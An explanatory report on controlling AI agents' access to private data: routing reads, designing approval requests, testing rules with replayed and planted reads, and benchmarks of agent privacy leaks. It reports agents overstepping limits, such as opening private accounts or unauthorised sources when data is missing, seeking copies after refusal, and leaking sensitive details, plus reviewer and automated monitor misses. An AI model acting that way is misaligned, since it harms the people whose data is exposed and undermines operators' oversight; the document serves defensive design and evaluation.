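The signs would have worked in five of the eight cases. The test is generous because these incidents suggested several of the signs, and because it leaves out improper reads that nobody noticed. It also doesn't measure false alarms. The signs would probably have failed in two cases, so an operator still needs other controls, such as a credential broker for the settings-file case and a check on outgoing web addresses for EchoLeak.

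### Routing the eight reads

For the supplier comparison, the operator can combine the warning signs with what it knows about each source:

| Proposed read | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's public price page | Allow, logged out | The supplier offers it to anyone |
| The same page, logged in | Use the logged-out page unless the comparison needs the firm's discount | The discount is private, but the manager is entitled to it |
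| Quotation open to "anyone with the link" | Allow if the manager supplied the link or the supplier sent it to the firm for this purchase; otherwise ask the manager | The supplier meant it for this use |
| Company's contract folder | Allow, but only these suppliers' contracts | The task needs them and the manager may see them |
| Colleague's mailbox | Ask the colleague | The manager can't consent for someone else |
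| Settings file holding passwords | Refuse | The task doesn't need it, and the loss could be very large |
| Open storage bucket at a guessed address | Refuse, and tell the manager | The owner may have exposed it by mistake, and the manager can ask |
| Public statistics service with a free key | Allow with the firm's own key | The figures are public, but another person's key is not the firm's to use |

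If the manager supplied the quotation link, the assistant needs to ask a person only about reading the mailbox. The settings file and the bucket also have warning signs, but a reviewer would add little there because those reads should almost always be refused. The assistant can finish the comparison without either.

Whether a read needs review can change during the task. If the assistant requests 40 contracts instead of three, or looks for a copy of a contract after the contract store has refused access to it, the program should hold the request for the manager. The program should also allow the assistant to read the contracts only if their contents will be checked before any leave the firm.

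If the colleague doesn't answer in time, the program should refuse the read and let the assistant continue without the mailbox. Anthropic does this in some unattended Claude Code runs, where the program denies the few calls that would still need approval.

### When nobody knows p or L

One objection to the cost comparison is that an operator can't know how likely a read is to be improper or how much loss it would cause. It can even be unclear what counts as improper. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and asked each whether the 125 actions were risky. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of them safe, while the cautious one rated only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less often than these simulated ones.

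The operator doesn't need exact values, however, because the decision depends only on which side of a threshold p falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule. If a system should answer whenever it is more than 80 per cent sure, it should answer at both 88 and 96 per cent. The operator can therefore choose a low and a high estimate for each quantity and check whether the decision stays the same.

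If p for the contract folder is between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent and L is between $1,000 and $10,000, allowing the read is the cheapest choice across the whole range. With a $2 review and a 13.6 per cent catch rate, asking a person is worthwhile only when p is above 0.15 per cent, even if L is $10,000.

Choosing the right person to ask can matter more than estimating the risk precisely. For the colleague's mailbox, suppose that p is between 10 and 60 per cent and L is between $1,000 and $50,000. If the manager reviews the request and does no better than the average tester, refusing is cheaper than asking throughout the range. But whether the read is proper depends largely on the colleague's own consent, so the colleague should make almost no mistakes. If the colleague makes none and a proper read is worth $50, asking is the cheapest option at $2, compared with $20 to $45 for refusing and at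 least $100 for allowing. This result depends on the colleague reading the request carefully, because at the highest values of p and L, missing even 1 per cent of improper reads would make refusing cheaper than asking.

Sometimes the decision differs across the range of estimates. The program may then be able to narrow the range without opening the data, for example by checking a file's owner or requesting only the column headings. If the decision is still unclear, the operator can refuse the read when the disclosure would be serious, or allow it when the worst likely loss is small.

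Estimates can also be consistently too high or too low. The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when a system has to estimate its confidence from data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* found that using separate thresholds for different classes improved the classification of satellite and other remote-sensing images. An operator can likewise set separate thresholds for payroll, contracts and mailboxes, so that a poor estimate for one doesn't affect the others.

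An operator that counts only its own losses will probably underestimate L. The estimate should also include the harm to the people whose data the agent reads and the cost of another organisation's investigation, even if nobody could make the operator pay for them.

For the most dangerous reads, a person's approval offers too little protection. Suppose that a file of live passwords opens a customer database, that a leak would cost $5 million, and that there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the read is improper. The average costs are:

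- allow: $5,000
- ask a person with a 13.6 per cent catch rate: about $4,320
- ask a person with an 89 per cent catch rate: about $550
- refuse: about $50, if a proper read is worth $50

Refusing would still have the lowest expected loss even if the chance were ten times smaller. The operator can put such reads on a deny list that no one can override from a prompt. Anthropic similarly restricts data leaving Claude Code. Auto mode's reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. For real emergencies, UT Austin's slides recommend a separate override with stronger identity checks, logging and a review afterwards.

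## Asking for approval and testing the rule

When a rule pauses a read for approval, the result depends on whether the right person sees the request and whether it gives them enough information to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which people approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55 per cent) when they saw a conventional prompt, and 29 of 120 (24 per cent) when they saw the most detailed of four displays.

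Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the layout mattered less. A chronological log with the same facts as the fullest display led to 39 unsafe approvals, compared with 29 for the fullest display, and that difference could be due to chance. The extra information may also have made people slightly less willing to approve legitimate requests, as approvals of those fell from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent. Even with all the facts, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

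### What the request should contain

Suppose that the purchasing assistant wants to search a colleague's mailbox for a supplier's delivery record. A poor request would read: "The purchasing assistant wants to use the mail search tool. Allow?" The colleague can't tell from this which messages the assistant would open, or why. A good request for the same read gives six facts:

| Fact | What the colleague sees |
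|---|---|
| Exact source | Your work mailbox, limited to 14 messages to or from Northfield Packaging since 1 June |
| Whose data it is | Yours and Northfield's; two of the messages also include a customer |
| Credential | A read-only key to your mailbox, held by the broker, which will pass on only these messages |
| Reason | Sam, the purchasing manager, asked for a comparison of box suppliers on price and reliability; the contract folder has no delivery records |
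| Use of the result | One paragraph in a report to Sam; our model provider will process the messages, and no supplier will receive them |
| Earlier refusals | The mail server refused the assistant at 10.42, when it tried Sam's account |

The colleague might agree to 12 of the messages and exclude the two that involve a customer. The refusal shows that Sam has no access to this mailbox. Without it, the colleague might assume that someone in IT had already approved the search.

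The reason lets the colleague compare the read with the purpose of the data. The colleague received these emails while managing deliveries. Comparing suppliers is close to that purpose, but reviewing the colleague's own performance would not be. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes an older method called purpose-based access control, in which a database makes this kind of comparison automatically.

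The program should fill in the source, credential and refusals from its own records and take the reason from the manager's request, because an attacker can influence the model's own account, as Silverlock warns. If the assistant changes the dates or the supplier's name after the colleague approves, the program has to ask again.

A request for approval can itself disclose private data. Suppose an agent asks to read an employee's emails and lists the subject lines in its request. This is harmless if the request goes to the employee, but if it goes to their manager, the manager will see a line such as "Your hospital appointment" before deciding whether to approve the read.

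### Who may approve

The manager can't approve this read because someone who may not open a mailbox can't give the assistant permission to open it. The manager's click shows only that the manager wants the data. Silverlock's design enforces this by applying the data owner's rules on top of the manager's permissions, so an approval can allow a read within those limits but can't extend them.

The right person depends on the data:

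| Data | Who decides |
|---|---|
| The user's own mailbox or notes | The user |
| Records the user may see for the task, such as supplier contracts | The firm, in advance, through the task's template; the user if the read shows a warning sign |
| A colleague's mailbox or notes | The colleague |
| Customer, payroll or medical records | Whoever is responsible for those records, such as a data steward |
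| Data about someone under investigation | A security or legal team, under a written policy |

The last row is an exception to the colleague's control. A firm usually provides its employees' mailboxes and may have a lawful reason to search one without warning its user. But the firm should name in advance the people who can approve such a search, and the manager who wants the data should not be one of them.

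A security team is a poor choice for routine questions because its staff can recognise a dangerous credential but seldom know whether a supplier comparison needs delivery emails. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the owner of a workflow work with a data steward, privacy reviewer or expert in the field to set the minimum data the workflow needs. The program enforces that minimum, and people review only the unclear cases. An item belongs in the minimum only if the task would fail without it, so an item that would merely help to confirm the answer is excluded.

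When an agent serves several people, it is harder to keep one person's approval from applying to another. In an example from Silverlock, Alice is allowed to see revenue data but Bob is not. If the agent stores an answer prepared with Alice's access and reuses it for Bob, he receives data that nobody approved for him. According to Silverlock, no widely used system is known to fully solve this problem. Keeping each person's work separate would prevent it, but the agent would lose the shared context.

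### Approving a plan or each read

An agent can ask for approval of all its expected reads before it starts. Wang and colleagues describe ACE, a research system that asks for one decision on an abstract plan instead of asking at each step. The coding agent Devin asks about its plan, then asks again when it submits the finished code. Some products also let the user comment on the plan, so the manager could remove a source without rejecting the rest.

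Users probably review plans more carefully than single prompts, since Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of prompts. A plan also lists reads together, so a reviewer who sees "staff directory", "absence records" and "medical insurance claims" may notice that the agent could work out who is ill. They might miss this if the agent asked about each read separately.

But the agent writes the plan before it knows what it will find, so the plan may leave out a source the task needs. A vague plan is worse, because "review relevant supplier information" could include almost any file in the firm. The operator can require the plan to list sources and limits, turn that list into a template that the program enforces, and require separate approval for reads outside it. Approval of a plan should not cover the colleague's mailbox unless the colleague also approves it.

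### How long an approval lasts

Silverlock proposes that every approval name a fixed resource, scope and lifetime. For the mailbox, the approval would allow the assistant to read the 14 messages for 15 minutes. It should also name the purpose, so that the assistant can't use the messages next month in a report on the colleague's work.

Broad approvals such as "always allow email" are a poor match for what people want. In the study reported in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants chose which data a future assistant could share with various apps. They could choose to always share, never share, or answer yes or no for now and have the assistant ask again next time. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which summarises the study, the 203 American participants made widely different choices, and the same person might share their location with one app but not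 another. An operator therefore shouldn't treat approval for one use as approval for a whole type of data, or apply one person's choice to everyone.

Ending each approval with the task is a sensible default. For a comparison that runs every Monday, though, the colleague could approve the same search for three months, as long as the supplier and recipient stay the same. The program should show active approvals in one place and let the colleague cancel them. Cancelling stops future reads, but the operator must separately delete any copies in the assistant's notes.

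### When nobody answers

Agents often ask for approval when nobody can respond. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, whose agent ran from 10 pm to 5 am. If such an agent asks for approval at midnight, it can wait, continue without the data or stop.

For the supplier comparison, the assistant should continue and state in its report that it had no access to delivery emails. Waiting makes sense if the task is useless without the data and a delay does little harm. The program should request the token only after the answer arrives, so it doesn't hold a valid token all night. Stopping is right when an incomplete result could be dangerous, for example when an agent preparing a prescription can't open the patient's allergy record.

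An agent that continues may look for the missing data elsewhere. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on tasks that lacked one fact. For instance, an agent booking a ride from an airport needed the arrival terminal. It could get the same answer by asking the user, checking a public flight page or opening the user's private travel account, which also contained passport details.

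The agents opened the private source in 30 per cent of successful runs when the user was available and in 45 per cent when the user was not. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b seemed the most careful model, at 10 per cent, mainly because it often asked the user. When it could not ask, its rate rose to 42 per cent. Telling the agents that a task was urgent made almost no difference.

*GapLeak* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which agents turned to sources they had no authority to use because they were missing information. Telling agents to use as little access as possible only partly reduced the disclosures that followed, and agents completed fewer tasks. If a request for approval goes unanswered, the program should therefore block other private routes to the same data, such as a backup of the mailbox or another colleague's copy. The agent can still use public sources.

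### Replaying logged reads

An operator can test a new rule without interrupting anyone by applying it to reads that agents have already made. A program goes through a month of logs in order and records which reads the rule would have held for approval, without repeating the reads. A person then examines the cases where the old and new rules differ. The test gives a good estimate of how many approval requests the new rule would produce.

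Replay is less useful for predicting what an agent would do next. If the new rule had refused the tenth read, the agent might have tried another source, and that attempt would not be in the log. An operator who adjusts the rule to fit one month's reads should test it on a different month, since a rule can fit old cases too closely.

The log must contain the facts that the rule uses. Silverlock lists facts such as the task, the person it was for, the source, the scope requested and the program's decision. The log rarely needs to include the full text of what the agent read. Even without that text, it will contain information about people, so the operator has to limit who can open it and how long it is kept.

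The approval record should also include the request as the reviewer saw it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that when approval happens in a separate system, the agent's log may preserve the outcome but not the evidence behind it. Without that evidence, nobody can tell whether a bad approval came from a careless reviewer or a poor request. The paper proposes a design that stores the decision with the workflow and checks it just before an irreversible action. Its experiments show that the design can work, but not that it works better than existing approval systems.

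### Planting improper reads

Replaying logged reads can't measure misses unless someone knows which reads were improper. A planted read solves this because the tester decides in advance that it is improper. The tester points the agent's request at a made-up mailbox or payroll table, so approving it exposes nobody's data.

The kinds of overreach in *PrivacyPeek* are useful as planted cases. They include opening a spreadsheet when the task named only a document, loading a patient's full history when the user asked for today's readings, and requesting every field of a record when the task needed only two. These are more like ordinary mistakes than a request for "all passwords" is, so they test a rule better.

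Suppose that the program stops all 300 of 300 planted reads. If the true miss rate were m, the chance of no misses would be:

(1 − m)³⁰⁰

If the miss rate m is 1 per cent, the chance of no misses in 300 planted reads is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent, and a higher miss rate makes that chance smaller. A tester who finds no misses can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of planted reads gives approximately the same upper limit when there are no misses. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

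The calculation assumes that the planted reads are independent and resemble the improper reads that agents make. Three hundred copies of one payroll request would test only one case. Even a varied set covers only the kinds of improper read that the tester thought of.

A test of a human reviewer needs to be smaller. If the operator adds three planted requests a week to one reviewer's queue, reaching 300 takes nearly two years, and adding them faster tires the reviewer. Even 30 can be useful: if the reviewer refuses 15 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 31 and 69 per cent, well above the 13.6 per cent catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

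Reviewers should know that they will be tested but not when, because a reviewer who expects a test that day will probably do better than usual. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* included unnecessary data in 5 of its 20 permission questions, and it cites earlier research in which people became more cautious after questions about privacy.

To compare two rules fairly, the operator should try both on the same actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses this design. All participants supervise the same simulated day, but some decide on every action, some decide only on the actions a model passes to them, and others write four standing rules beforehand.

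After any change, the tester should rerun the cases that the old version caught. When Apollo Research retested Claude Code's automated reviewer on attacks Anthropic had not seen, the revised version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught.

### Grading reads that went ahead

Planted reads don't show how many improper reads occur in real work. To find that out, people have to grade a sample of the reads that the rule allowed. Two graders should judge each read separately, using the task and the access policy, and discuss any disagreement. They can usually decide from the source and the reason for the read, without opening the data.

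A clean sample is weaker evidence here than in the planted test. In the hypothetical week, the rule held 59 of 1,000 reads and allowed the other 941. If graders check 300 allowed reads from several months and find none improper, up to about 1 per cent of allowed reads could still be improper, or about 9 a week. Agents made only 10 improper reads a week in total, so the rule could be missing almost all of them.

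The operator can learn more from the same effort by grading a larger share of the risky reads, such as those of private files, those of sources new to the task and those made just after a refusal. It must then weight the results to estimate the overall rate of improper reads. If graders check all 50 risky reads and one in ten of the other 891, each improper read they find in the second group counts as ten.

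### Four measures to watch

| Measure | Bad value | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per session | Rising towards 50 | The rule is too broad, or the templates don't fit the work |
| Approval rate | Close to 100 per cent | Most questions are unnecessary, or reviewers approve without reading |
| | Falling sharply | Agents are asking for the wrong sources, or someone is attacking them |
| Decision time | A second or two | Reviewers aren't reading the request |
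| | Many hours | The request lacks facts, or went to the wrong person |
| Misses found later | Rising | The rule has a gap, or graders are checking more reads |
| | None for months | The rule works, or nobody is looking |

Most of these values could have an innocent or a worrying explanation, so the operator has to read them together. A 99 per cent approval rate is acceptable if reviewers also refuse most planted requests. If they approve those too, the operator should reduce the number of questions before retraining anyone.

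Counts of refusals can mislead in the same way. Vorwerck reports that auto mode refused something in about 10 per cent of sessions at the software company Gusto, and presents this as evidence that it works without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure would be the same if every refusal had been a false alarm. Gusto's staff would have to grade a sample of the refusals to estimate how many were.

### Benchmarks of what agents take and disclose

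Researchers have built standard tests of whether agents handle private data properly when nobody is attacking them. Some measure what an agent reads, and others what it passes on. These tests can help an operator choose a model and design planted reads.

*PrivacyPeek* tests whether agents read more sensitive data than a task requires. Each of its 1,182 cases can be completed with a set minimum of data. Zhang and colleagues found that agents took sensitive data beyond that minimum in 6.8 per cent of cases with Llama-3.2-3B and 52 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The small Llama model completed far fewer tasks, and in general the agents that completed more also took more. GPT-5.1 was an exception, with the second-highest completion rate but excess sensitive data taken in only 20.6 per cent of cases. All ten models tested are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

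Instructions helped only partly. A privacy instruction reduced the rate from 20.6 to 11.8 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2 to 36.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *PrivacySkills*, an instruction to prefer the least intrusive source reduced the average only from 30 to 29 per cent. Labels that rated each source's intrusiveness reduced it to 23 per cent, and the instruction and labels together reduced it to 15 per cent. Biéchy and colleagues used only 55 invented tasks, but the combination worked best for all five models. An operator can add both with little effort, as long as the program also blocks the private sources that a task doesn't need.

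Earlier benchmarks tested whether models disclose private information. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) turned 493 privacy norms into situations such as an assistant writing to an employee's manager after seeing in the employee's calendar that he is looking for another job. GPT-4 leaked the sensitive information in 26 per cent of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39 per cent, even when instructed to protect privacy.

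*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of an online shop, GitLab and Reddit. Each task came with a document that mixed useful facts with irrelevant sensitive ones. Without a privacy instruction, leak rates ranged from about 10 per cent for a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent to 46 per cent for GPT-4o mini. As *PrivacyFlow* (2026) points out, the benchmark supplies the sensitive data in the prompt and counts any use of it as a leak, regardless of who receives it. The benchmark therefore can't show whether an agent would have opened the document unnecessarily.

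Both papers argue that a model's answers to questions about privacy make its behaviour look better than it is. *AgentDAM*'s evidence for this is more mixed than its conclusion. Its comparison of answers with behaviour appears to use the agents' task-completion scores instead of their privacy scores. With the privacy scores from the main results, the claim holds clearly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but both Llama models behaved better than their answers suggested. Testing what an agent does is still safer than relying on its answers.

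The most current results come from Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, who tested 12 combinations of a model and a framework, the program that runs it. The 936 tasks use 11 applications, including email, calendars and Slack. In one, an HR employee asks for a candidate update, and an agent using GPT-6 Astra sends the hiring manager details of a background check as well. These are some of the results:

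| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

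These rates are much higher than an operator should expect in ordinary work. The researchers worded the tasks to make unnecessary disclosure more likely, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only the tasks on which another agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked. The comparisons between agents are more useful. Opus 5's leak rate was about 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so an operator should test the model and framework together. One run without a leak is also weak evidence that the agent won't leak when it repeats the task every week.

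The agents protected obvious secrets best. On average, they leaked 17 per cent of credit card details, but 77 per cent of booking details and 85 per cent of personal preferences. A rule that checks only for card numbers and passwords would therefore cover data the agents already tend to protect and miss what they leak most often.

Most of these benchmarks test one task at a time, so they miss leaks from one task into the next, as *PrivacyFlow* points out. An operator can test for these leaks by letting the assistant read the 14 approved messages for the manager's report, asking it the next day to email a rival supplier, and checking whether the email contains anything from the messages.
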